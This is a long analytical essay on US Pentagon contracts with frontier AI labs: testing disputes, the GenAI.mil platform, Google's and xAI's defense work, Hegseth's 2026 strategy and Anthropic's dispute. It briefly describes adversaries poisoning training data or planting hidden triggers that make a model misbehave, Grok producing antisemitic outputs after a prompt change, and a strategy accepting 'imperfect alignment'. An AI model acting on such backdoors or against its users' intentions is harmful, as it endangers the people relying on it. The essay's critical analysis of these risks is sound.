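Trope (2026) explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the Pentagon needs rights to modify and upgrade military AI systems with or without the contractor's help, since new threats may appear after delivery. Such rights might be less useful than they sound for an agent built on Claude or Gemini. The Pentagon could own all the code connecting the agent to a supply database and still be unable to change the underlying model if the lab kept the weights. Anthropic has told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights (*Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*).

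Reuse in the other direction matters more for the AI race. A contract could, and probably should, forbid a lab from training its commercial models on military documents. It would be much harder to stop engineers who noticed that their model was bad at reading maintenance logs from fixing that weakness for all the lab's customers in the next version.

### Adapting a model or shaping the next one

Suppose the Pentagon gives a lab 500 supply problems, with answers written by experienced logistics officers, and the lab's current model gets 60 percent of them right. The engineers might first leave the model unchanged and improve the software around it, such as by letting it search the parts catalog before it answers. If that failed, they could fine-tune a separate copy of the model on military records. Both approaches adapt an existing model, and the lab's other customers would not notice either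 one.

The lab could also add more logistics problems to the training of its next main model. A military trial would then have changed the model the lab trains for all its customers. The change still would not meet the test of goals unless the Pentagon had required it. Even if it had, airlines and retailers also want a model that understands supply chains.

The terms of the agreements differ in how far they could reach:

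| Term | Whose agreement | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Building agents | All four | The software around an existing model |
| Fine-tuning on military data | Anthropic's, by the company's account | A separate copy of a model |
| Testing and refining "Mission Models" | OpenAI's, as amended | A separate military version; details withheld |
| Benchmark datasets | All four | The software, a copy or the next main model |
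| Briefings on missions and threats | All four | Possibly the next main model, or its release date |
| "Iterative refinement of frontier AI models" | All four | Unclear |

The first three are forms of adaptation. In its July 2025 statement, Anthropic promised working prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data" and said it would draw on Claude Gov. The pattern continued more than a year later, when *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the early deployment of "military-tuned" frontier models.

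The benchmark datasets and briefings could affect more than the prototypes. The contracts say that briefings on missions and threats may "inform development / release of technologies". "Development" might mean only the prototype, but it might also mean the lab's next model. A lab that heard of an urgent military need could also decide to release a model earlier. The wording doesn't require this, and nothing that The Intercept quotes obliges a lab to use a benchmark in training, reach a certain score or have a new model ready by a certain date.

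All four agreements use the same words to describe "iterative refinement" as a benefit the Pentagon hoped the exchange would bring. No other phrase in them sounds as much like joint development of frontier models, but a lab could satisfy it by adjusting a fine-tuned copy every few months. One of the hidden deliverables may require more specific refinement work, but the readable text does not.

Information about future models seems to go mostly from the labs to the state. OpenAI offered its government customers "insight into what's coming next" to help them plan, and all four contracts call for projections of future trends from the labs. By planning around what the labs intend to build, the government is following their schedule. It could also use that early knowledge to ask for changes, which is probably the easiest way for the agreements to become something closer to state direction. On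 the evidence so far, though, the agreements helped the Pentagon adapt what the labs were already making and gave the labs a close view of what it might pay for next.

### The dispute over testing

The four awards quickly drew criticism, mainly over whether anyone had checked the models first. DefenseScoop asked CDAO what it had done before the awards to show that the models could be trusted for military work. A defense official replied that the Pentagon would "assess both the opportunities and risks" as part of the prototyping and was using "risk management practices" throughout. The official added that every deployment would comply with security policies, but declined to elaborate.

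Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, thought this was a poor answer to an easy question. He was the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon formed in 2018 and later merged into CDAO. He told DefenseScoop that officials should simply have said they would work with the companies to understand how each had tested its model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses. When he ran the center, he kept sensitive details from reporters but felt he owed the public a general account of testing.

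Shanahan said he was "all for" letting staff experiment with the models. He worried about operational use, such as in an intelligence assessment or a war plan, where a model that invents facts could do serious damage. Before any such use, he wanted to see both the companies' own test results and tests run by the government. He also asked whether the labs had handed over their weights, which would let the government do much more than it can with ordinary access. Because Anthropic refuses to share its weights, government testers can prompt Claude and study its answers, but cannot examine its internal workings or retrain it.

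Heidy Khlaaf, the critic of OpenAI's 2024 policy change who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued that proper testing takes much longer than CDAO had spent on these awards. She said the models would probably fail the standards for critical military systems. The Pentagon had also recently halved the office that oversees operational testing of new weapons and equipment. She saw all this as a sign that the department was giving up safeguards dating from the 1980s to adopt AI faster.

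She also did not accept that experiments are harmless. If the military fine-tunes a model on secret data, someone with access to the model may be able to extract that data from its answers. An adversary may have planted false material in the web pages used for training, or a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave only in certain circumstances. Even routine office uses can cause harm, she said, because small errors in paperwork can accumulate and affect decisions about the use of force.

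The Pentagon's position is better than its official made it sound. It was paying for prototypes, and nobody can test an agent that orders spare parts before it is built. Khlaaf's strongest examples also concern what happens after signing. They are good reasons to check a model before giving it secret data, but the Pentagon could sign a contract first and withhold the data until the checks were done. The official's silence also did not show that no tests had taken place. In Anthropic's case, the Pentagon already had about four months' experience with Claude Gov, though that is a poor substitute for testing it.

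Grok was much harder to defend because, shortly before the award to xAI, an update led it to produce racist and antisemitic comments, praise Hitler and call itself "MechaHitler". Khlaaf blamed a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model, and said it showed how much control a supplier could have over a military system. The incident supports Shanahan's call for the government to do its own testing. That testing would have to continue for as long as the company could change the model, since a test in June would have missed a fault that xAI introduced in July.

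Of the four labs, only Anthropic answered DefenseScoop's questions. It cited its "rigorous safety testing", an international certificate for its AI management, and public rankings in which Claude did well at resisting manipulation and not inventing facts. None of these measures performance on military tasks, and the company gave no details of any tests done with or for the Pentagon.

Reason's *Pentagon Awards up to $200 Million to AI Companies* objected on other grounds. It called the awards corporate welfare and found ideological bias in the models, with Anthropic and xAI the most concerning. The corporate welfare charge looks weak given how little the Pentagon had actually committed. The worry about bias overlaps with Khlaaf's, since both concern a supplier's power to decide what a model tells the military.

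If the critics are right, the Pentagon sped up deployment by testing too little beforehand. That would be a serious fault in a buyer of military equipment, but it would not have made any lab train its next model sooner. The risk forecasts in the contracts are more directly connected to the race. According to The Intercept, the contracts credit the labs with "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and state that their help can prevent "strategic surprise" for the Pentagon from future models. Khlaaf called it a conflict of interest for companies to report on the dangers of their own products, and said that their forecasts so far had offered little evidence and focused on risks that suited them, such as an AI arms race. The labs know more than anyone else about what they will release next, so the Pentagon should ask them. But a lab that warns of a race with China also has a product to sell for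 that race, so officials need some other way to judge whether the warning is true.

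## Google and xAI on the Pentagon's AI platform

The labs did most of their work under the July 2025 agreements out of public view, but GenAI.mil is much more visible. The Pentagon opened this website on 9 December 2025 to give about three million staff access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. It added Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026. Google had walked away from a military AI program in 2018 and promised not to build weapons, a promise it later took back. xAI was a young company that had made no such promise and had almost no government record before 2025.

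### Google's exit from Project Maven

In September 2017 Google took a contract under Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyse military imagery with AI. Google's software identified objects in low-resolution drone video. Google later said the contract was limited and mainly intended to save lives. Thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned in protest the next month, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018).

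Google finished the contract but sought no further work on Maven. Days after confirming this, it published its AI principles. Pichai promised that Google would not build weapons, or anything else meant mainly to injure people or directly help others do so. He also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The company said the principles were meant to clarify how customers could use a new and disruptive technology, and gave the protests little credit.

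The pledge still allowed a lot of military work. Pichai said Google would continue its military work in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue, and Google's cloud division added "productivity tools". An office chatbot for soldiers fits that description, so Google could probably have supplied GenAI.mil without breaking its 2018 promise. The principles also said that Google would consider whether it was providing a general-purpose tool or building a custom one, a distinction that outlasted the pledge.

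The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, and the program's software grew into the Maven Smart System. Google lost the follow-on work, but nobody has reported that the government penalized it for leaving.

### Why Google dropped the pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI lab Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained why in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, and that governments and standards bodies had since published their own frameworks for it. They also cited a global competition for AI leadership. They thought democracies should lead, and that companies should help governments build AI that "supports national security".

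The spread of AI might explain why Google needed more detailed rules, but it is a poor reason to drop the rule on weapons. The argument about competition is more relevant, and it closely resembles the one Meta used three months earlier to open Llama to the military. In their post, Hassabis and Manyika did not mention the promises they were removing. When AFP asked about the promises, a Google spokesperson referred the agency to the same post, according to AFP's report in Fortune (2025).

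AFP also noted that Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks before. Google may well have wanted to please the new administration, but no official is known to have asked for the change. Meta and OpenAI had both loosened their rules in 2024 and were already finding military partners, which gave Google an ordinary commercial reason to follow them into a large market.

Google still promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also said it would consider whether a job needed "bespoke research and development" or could use technology already widely available. Gemini on an office computer clearly falls into the widely available category.

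### xAI's government business

xAI was about two years old when it received its Pentagon agreement in July 2025. It launched Grok for Government on the same day, offering its products to federal, state and local agencies. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* reports that the company also made these products available for any federal office to buy.

xAI offered the government more than a chatbot. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) reports that the company promised to build custom models for national security and scientific work, let customers run them in classified settings, and provide engineers with security clearances to support them. xAI was openly offering to shape its models around the government's needs, so the state had little reason to pressure it.

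The award drew criticism because it came a week after Grok's "MechaHitler" outputs. A Pentagon representative responded only that the department was "excited to work" with xAI and the other companies. Critics objected again in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would be available on Pentagon networks, including classified ones. Hegseth had appeared with Musk before SpaceX employees in Texas the same day. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* described Grok as a chatbot with Saudi and Qatari backing, known for a partisan and even Nazi slant and for its willingness to create sexually explicit images of children.

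Musk was also connected to the administration through Katie Miller, an ally there who joined xAI after he left the government. She is married to Stephen Miller, Trump's deputy chief of staff for policy, and promoted Grok online as the "only truth-seeking AI" available to the government. These ties look bad, but they don't show that xAI won its agreement through them, since three rivals received the same ceiling on the same terms.

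The quarrel between Musk and Trump in June 2025 showed how much each side needed the other. Trump threatened the contracts of Musk's companies, which had won more than $38 billion in government work over the years. Musk in turn suggested he would retire SpaceX's Dragon capsule, then NASA's main way to get astronauts to the International Space Station. A month later, xAI received its Pentagon agreement.

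Musk merged xAI into SpaceX in 2026, and the Pentagon now calls the supplier of its version of Grok "Starshield AI". The merger gave both sides more to lose in any future dispute. The government could punish the lab by threatening SpaceX's launch business, but it also depends on those launches. The two sides have had no such dispute over Grok's terms, because xAI accepted the Pentagon's demand to allow any lawful use.

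### How GenAI.mil works

The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a team within the Pentagon's research and engineering office, built GenAI.mil. Staff log in from a work computer, choose a model, and type a question or upload files. The site uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the supplied documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The model can therefore answer from a command's own regulations, even if they weren't in its training data. Gemini can also use Google Search. CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) promised that this would make Gemini's outputs reliable, but that claim is too strong because a model can misread a correct search result.

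Staff can also set up agents for repeated tasks. ChatGPT lets them save instructions and files as a "custom GPT", and Grok has reusable "playbooks" that store a team's method for a task. In June 2026 CDAO began moving its search tool for defense policy documents onto the platform, starting with Gemini.

GenAI.mil may hold controlled unclassified information up to Impact Level 5, but nothing classified. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) reports that the Navy also prohibits its staff from entering personally identifiable information or protected health information. This restricts personnel work, one of the most obvious uses for an office chatbot, because personnel files are full of such details.

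Pentagon technology officials worried early on that commercial chatbots would store what staff typed and later train on it. Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) quotes OpenAI's assurance that data on the platform stays in the government environment and is not used to train or improve the company's public or commercial models.

### How many people use it, and for what

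Hegseth launched the platform with a memo ordering all staff to log in, learn the system and work it into their daily routines immediately (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). Staff also saw a pop-up with the words "I want YOU to use AI". At least one senior Army official's office wondered whether hackers had sent it, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

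Use of GenAI.mil grew quickly once people knew the platform was real. The Pentagon counted 1.1 million unique users by February 2026 and 1.7 million by July. The latest figure, from September, is more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026), a few weeks after ChatGPT and Grok were added. The new models probably attracted some of the extra users, though the Pentagon has not published a breakdown by model.

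Some of the growth came from closing or replacing older tools. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that the military had just 80,000 AI users in December 2025. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* reports that an Air Force chatbot, NIPRGPT, had reached 700,000 users before it shut down that month. Michael may have been counting daily users or leaving out experimental systems. Either way, many people on GenAI.mil had already used AI at work. The Navy also ordered its organisations to move to the platform by 30 April 2026, so the totals partly reflect orders to use it.

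DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* quotes Michael telling the same audience that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day". That is hard to reconcile with the platform's own totals from a few weeks before. In May, CDO Magazine (2026) reported 1.3 million users and just over 57 million prompts since the launch. This comes to about 44 prompts per user in more than five months, or roughly two a week, though a minority may use it constantly.

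The same caution applies to agents. Staff had created more than 100,000 of them by June, and the May figures show about 870,000 agent sessions, or around nine per agent. Staff probably tried many agents a few times and then abandoned them.

Most of the known uses are clerical. Michael mentioned job descriptions and a yearly report to Congress that once took 200 hours of staff time and now takes five. OpenAI suggested travel forms, supply updates and disaster planning. In the most military example, the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the platform to write a complete operations order for an exercise covering US Southern Command's region. The Pentagon told Congress that nine writers finished the order in six weeks, while a much larger staff would traditionally need six to nine months.

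The Pentagon chose these examples, and all of them measure time. They do not show how many errors the nine writers found or missed. An analyst named Tsukerman told ClearanceJobs that errors could become harder to detect because the result looks polished. That risk is greater for an operations order than for a job description.

Officials say they do not want to use GenAI.mil's models for combat. The Pentagon is testing other tools for that purpose on classified networks. This separation may become less clear, because Cameron Stanley, who heads CDAO, said the Pentagon was considering higher classification levels for GenAI.mil itself (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

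### Why Grok and ChatGPT took until August 2026

The Pentagon announced in December 2025 that Grok would join the platform as soon as early 2026. It announced ChatGPT in February without giving a date. Neither was ready until months later, and Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) explains much of the delay. The ordinary ChatGPT is not allowed to hold controlled unclassified information, so engineers had to build a version in a separate environment. They needed to find computing power for it, keep track of users and their security conditions, and anticipate what users would ask.

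DISA, which sets the Pentagon's cloud security rules, builds such an environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers might get in or the model might get out. OpenAI began this work in February. In June one of its officials expected to launch in early July, but the work took almost two months longer. That is still fairly quick for the Pentagon. Stanley said getting an authority to operate there can take up to two years.

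Grok's delay is harder to explain. Breaking Defense counted it among the models on the site in February, but the Pentagon had only announced an agreement by then. The same security tests probably caused much of the delay. Neither the Pentagon nor xAI has said whether Grok's record of offensive outputs lengthened it. Google may have had an easier start because it owns both Gemini and a cloud business that already served the government.

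Officials had also planned to add Claude, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon ended those plans. As a result, Google was the platform's only model supplier for almost nine months, even though the Pentagon had said from the start that it wanted several.

### Google's agreement for classified work

In late April 2026 Google amended its existing Pentagon contract to make Gemini available on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The military uses such networks for work including mission planning and weapons targeting (Reuters, *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports*, 2026). In 2018 Google had given up a contract for recognising objects in drone video, but its new terms would let the Pentagon use Gemini to help choose what to strike, as long as the law allowed it.

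The contract is secret, and its reported limits come from an anonymous source who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, the two sides agreed that the military should not use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google has no veto over how the government uses the models. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* calls these guardrails advisory, which seems right, since the Pentagon also decides what counts as appropriate oversight.

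Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* states that the deal also requires Google to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The Next Web says only that the government can request such changes. If Built In is right, Google gave up some control over when Gemini refuses, one of the few controls a lab could still have on a classified network. Changing a filter usually takes much less work than training a new model, so the term need not affect the Gemini that everyone else uses.

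Google signed despite opposition from many employees. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, told them in a memo that Google had "proudly worked with defense departments" since its earliest days, according to Value the Markets' *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*. Walker's claim is true but omits Maven. He also endorsed what he called a consensus that today's AI is unsuitable for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. He did not explain how Google would check that the Pentagon agreed.

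Google did refuse one project, withdrawing in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to develop swarms of voice-controlled autonomous drones. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. It fits the distinction Google had kept since 2018, because the contest required the company to build something for a weapon, while the classified agreement only supplies a general model. The distinction spares Google's engineers from working on drones, but it would matter much less to someone hit by a strike that officers planned with the general model.

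Nobody has reported a penalty for the withdrawal, and the Pentagon expanded Google's contract two months later. So the government will apparently tolerate a lab that declines to build a particular weapon. Anthropic, by contrast, wanted the right to forbid certain uses of a model it had already supplied. Google signed after seeing how the Pentagon responded to that request.

### What hold the platform gives the Pentagon

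Two million weekly users would be a lot for most software companies, but they are a small part of the market for Google or OpenAI. They also want much the same things as other office workers. If Google improves Gemini's summaries of contracts for the Pentagon, it would have had good reason to do so for its business customers anyway. OpenAI has also promised not to train its public or commercial models on the platform's data, so users' millions of documents should not shape the next ChatGPT, though the company can still learn which features people like.

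Having several suppliers gives the Pentagon more influence. One official told Nextgov that Gemini was better for search and ChatGPT for text, and that staff should be able to choose. The Department of War said that adding Grok would help by "eliminating vendor lock", meaning dependence on one company. If Google objected to a future contract term, staff could switch to another model the same day. Threatening to leave therefore gives each lab less leverage than it did when Gemini was the only model on the site.

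The labs also have some leverage over the Pentagon. Custom GPTs and Grok playbooks are each tied to one company's product, so a unit that relies on them would have to rebuild its routines if it switched suppliers. Staff also get used to a particular tool. Removing a supplier would therefore be inconvenient, though probably less serious than removing one from classified operations.

There is no sign that GenAI.mil has made any lab train a model sooner. The platform launched ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 Terra and promised the newer GPT-5.6 Terra "soon", according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The Pentagon's security process was lagging behind OpenAI's releases. One official told DefenseScoop that the department was moving at "wartime speed", which fits the sudden launch in December but not the eight months that followed.

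Officials still want the labs to move quickly. Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". An office platform gives that official little power to enforce this view, because a lab could slow the training of its next model while keeping its current one running on GenAI.mil.

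## The January 2026 strategy: speed and unrestricted use as conditions of purchase

On 9 January 2026, a month after GenAI.mil opened, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a six-page memorandum on how the whole military should buy and use AI, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). It was the Pentagon's third AI strategy in four years. Defense One found that it had much in common with the Biden administration's 2023 strategy, which also promoted rapid adoption of commercial models. Hegseth added firmer deadlines, a list of lead projects, and new terms requiring labs to deliver their latest models quickly and let the military use them for any lawful purpose.

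### A race to put AI to use

Hegseth wrote that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He meant mainly a race to deploy AI. In his account, private companies were already advancing the technology at an accelerating pace, and the military's job was to put it to use faster than its adversaries. He told CDAO to measure how quickly the lead projects got AI into use, and to rank a larger group of projects "by speed and impact". Future funding would depend mainly on how much people used each system and how much it helped their missions. However, the Pentagon can inflate usage by ordering staff to log in, as it did with GenAI.mil. Military exercises without meaningful use of AI could lose funding.

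Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that a model reliably does what its developers and users intend. Hegseth did not define the word, and since the passage is about cycle times and adoption rates, he could conceivably have meant agreement among Pentagon offices. If he meant the researchers' sense, he was asking the military to accept models that sometimes act against their users' intentions. Hegseth did not distinguish between uses where that may be tolerable, such as filling in travel forms, and uses where it is much more dangerous, such as suggesting targets.

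### The seven lead projects

Hegseth named seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months. Every military department, combatant command and defense agency had 30 days to pick at least three projects of its own to follow the first seven.

| Project | Area | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Have combat units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
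| Agent Network | Warfighting | Build AI agents that help commanders plan and manage battles |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Improve simulations of combat against opponents that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into new weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Make deterrence more active and its results easier to measure |
| GenAI.mil | Office work and general use | Give three million staff access to leading models |
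| Enterprise Agents | Office work | Write a standard method for building and deploying office agents |

Progress was uneven. GenAI.mil was already running when Hegseth signed the memorandum. But when Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, described the other projects in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) in May, his office had only recently invited companies to submit proposals for Swarm Forge.

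Agent Network launched in late June, shortly before its six-month deadline. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Agent Network builds on Palantir's command software and on agent-coordination tools from Lumbra, a smaller company. The announcement also credits unnamed "frontier AI companies".

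The Pentagon promised that Agent Network would not select or strike targets on its own. In January, Hegseth had described a broader role for it, from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reported continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents. A commander who picks from a short list still makes the decision, but the software has already discarded most of the alternatives, and the commander may not have time to find out why.

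The government chose all seven goals, but they are goals for applications. As publicly described, none requires a lab to train a new frontier model.

### The 30-day rule

Under the heading "AI Model Parity", Hegseth complained that the Pentagon could not keep working with models that were "months or years old". He told CDAO to arrange with suppliers for the military to have the latest models within 30 days of public release. The ability to do this was to be "a primary procurement criterion" for future model purchases.

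The 30 days start when the company releases the model, and the company picks the release date. If a lab plans to release a model on 1 April, the Pentagon would want it running by 1 May. If the lab's testers then find a problem and the lab postpones the release to 1 June, the Pentagon's date moves to 1 July, and the lab has broken no rule. A lab might even delay the public release until its government version is nearly ready, to make the 30 days easier to meet.

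The rule therefore mainly puts pressure on the people who install, secure and test a model between its release and its military use, and who must repeat some of that work for every new version. Jack Shanahan, who had asked how the Pentagon tested the models it bought in 2025, supported moving fast but warned in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen".

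A month would be much faster than in the past. Microsoft needed 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy*. The Pentagon has come closest to the new standard with Google. *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced two more Gemini models for GenAI.mil on 27 April 2026. Staff had already been using one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a preview for several weeks, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). Whether the Pentagon met its own rule depends partly on whether a preview counts as deployment.

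The Pentagon clearly fell short of the speed requirement with OpenAI. Staff could first use ChatGPT 203 days after OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced it, and they did not get the newest model. Later models should arrive faster, since a first installation takes longer than an update. But much of the delay came from the government's own security work, which makes the requirement an awkward way to choose between suppliers, because a lab could lose points for delays at the Defense Information Systems Agency. Nobody has reported that the Pentagon turned down a model for arriving late.

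### The order for "any lawful use"

Hegseth wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the undersecretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. This requirement seems broad enough to cover contracts with companies such as Palantir that supply a lab's model as part of their own product. A lab could then face the same demand from its business partners as from the Pentagon.

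The order replaces a company's rules with the law, which leaves many questions unsettled. Defense One pointed out that AI would only have to meet the legal standard that applies to military force in general. Hegseth did not withdraw the Pentagon's older preference for human control over autonomous weapons, or explain how it fits with the new term. Commanders might interpret that preference differently, or ignore it. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the strategy, adds that the clause moves responsibility for managing the risks from the supplier to the government. That may be appropriate, but only if the government has enough skilled people to do the work. The commentary says retirements, buyouts and layoffs have shrunk its purchasing workforce.

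The Pentagon had not released its standard wording by February, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), and it seems not to have published an official text since. It still got the term into individual deals. Within days of Google's agreement in late April, the Pentagon announced that seven companies, including Google, had accepted the term for classified networks, according to a Guardian report summarised by Claw Times. Anthropic refused the term, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk.

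Two labs can accept the same phrase and still keep different amounts of control. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, while Google reportedly agreed to change its filters when officials ask. A presidential memorandum reinforced the policy in June. Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum's effect "depends on the contract you write".

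Civilian agencies have moved in a similar direction. GSA, the government's general purchasing agency, drafted a clause that would have given the government a license to use a contractor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose" (Thompson Hine, *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI*). Around 1 October, GSA issued an AI purchasing policy for immediate use, after making some changes in response to public comments (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). If such terms become normal across the government, a lab will find it harder to avoid them by giving up only its military sales.

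### Objectivity as a condition of sale

Hegseth banned models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful" answers. This directive reaches further than the others into how a lab trains its models. He gave CDAO 90 days, until 9 April, to set benchmarks for objectivity, which would also be a primary criterion for purchases.

Forecast International doubts that a supplier could meet such a standard precisely. A language model learns from what people have written, and open-ended questions have no independent measure of truth. A benchmark could check whether a model gets the date of a battle right, but testers would have to use their own judgment to score its account of who was to blame for the war.

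The Pentagon's later guidance relies more on paperwork than on test scores. On 20 October John Tenaglia, who oversees its contracting policy, sent buyers templates for obtaining information from suppliers and writing "unbiased AI" terms into contracts. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that he based them on a July 2025 executive order by President Trump and the White House instructions for carrying it out. Compliance with the order and instructions is mandatory, but each part of the military may adapt the templates' wording to the risk of a particular purchase.

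If a lab changed its main model to satisfy these terms, the government would have influenced what the lab trains for everyone. But the lab could instead build separate models for government customers, as Anthropic had already done with Claude Gov. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* says some suppliers may need such a "bifurcated product strategy", and describes a tension between the "any lawful use" term and the safety guardrails common in commercial products. Neither approach would give a lab much reason to train its next model sooner.

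### A board that can waive the rules

Hegseth told the Pentagon to treat whatever slows AI down as a wartime obstacle. His list of "blockers" includes authorities to operate, testing, certification, contracting, hiring and restrictions on sharing data. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, may waive any requirement that does not come from a statute, including the Pentagon's own instructions. The undersecretary for research and engineering sets up the board and also receives the monthly reports on how fast the projects are moving, so the official with the power to grant waivers has a strong interest in speed.

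*Governance as a "Blocker"* argues that this turns oversight from a basic requirement into something officials can negotiate away. That worry is fair for testing but less persuasive for some other items. For example, Hegseth wanted one part of the Pentagon to accept security approvals that another part had already granted, which could save months without removing the original check. The memorandum puts duplicate paperwork and independent tests on the same list, so the board's value depends on whether it can separate the two. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a record of what the board has waived.

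### What the strategy does to a lab's schedule

Hegseth left the development of frontier models to private companies. He promised substantial spending on access to computing power. But the only sum he mentioned was the "hundreds of billions" that private investors were putting into American AI, which he wanted the military to take advantage of. The Pentagon is finding uses for AI that companies have already invented, which Forecast International contrasts with technologies such as GPS that came largely out of military research.

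One heading in Hegseth's strategy reads "Competition > Centralized Planning", but this is weaker evidence against state direction than it seems, because the passage beneath it is mostly about small teams competing inside the Pentagon. Hegseth did not set targets for what the next models must do and when, which a government trying to direct AI development would probably have done.

The case on the other side depends on indirect pressure. If a lab's safety team wants to delay a release by six weeks, the 30-day rule does not penalize the delay, but a rival may release a stronger model in the meantime and have it on GenAI.mil a month later. Military staff can switch to it the same day, and the Pentagon's funding is supposed to follow usage. The lab's sales team would therefore have another reason to object to the delay. The safety team would also find it harder to argue that the government will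 reward careful work, since the defense secretary has written that slowness is the greater risk.

That pressure is real, but a lab with a weaker model would also lose banks and software companies, which bring in far more money. The Pentagon adds to a commercial race that was already fast. It could have more influence after a model's release, when a cautious lab might prefer to watch how the model behaves among ordinary users before putting it on a military network, and thirty days leaves little time for that. No lab is known to have started a training run earlier or shortened its safety testing because of Hegseth's memorandum, although outsiders would rarely learn of such a decision.

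## Anthropic's refusal and the supply chain designation

The Pentagon had already been pressing Anthropic for months to accept an "any lawful use" term when Hegseth ordered such terms into the department's AI contracts in January 2026. Anthropic conceded most points but refused two. The government then tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and defense contractor. Anthropic sued in two courts and won in one. The order of events is clearer here than in the other deals because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded most of them as undisputed fact.

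### The two limits Anthropic kept

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions, but it kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, said in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that autonomous warfare could involve Claude identifying a military target, determining that the conditions for an attack were met, and launching the strike.

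From early December until 4 March, Amodei exchanged polite emails and draft contract wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. On 15 January Amodei explained Anthropic's proposed limits in detail. He wrote that they were based on the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and were not "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

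By then both sides were also arguing in public. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for firm limits on the abuse of AI within democracies, and he returned to the subject in a *New York Times* interview on 12 February. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars". Anthropic later argued in court that the government had punished it for speaking out.

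### Why the Pentagon wanted no veto

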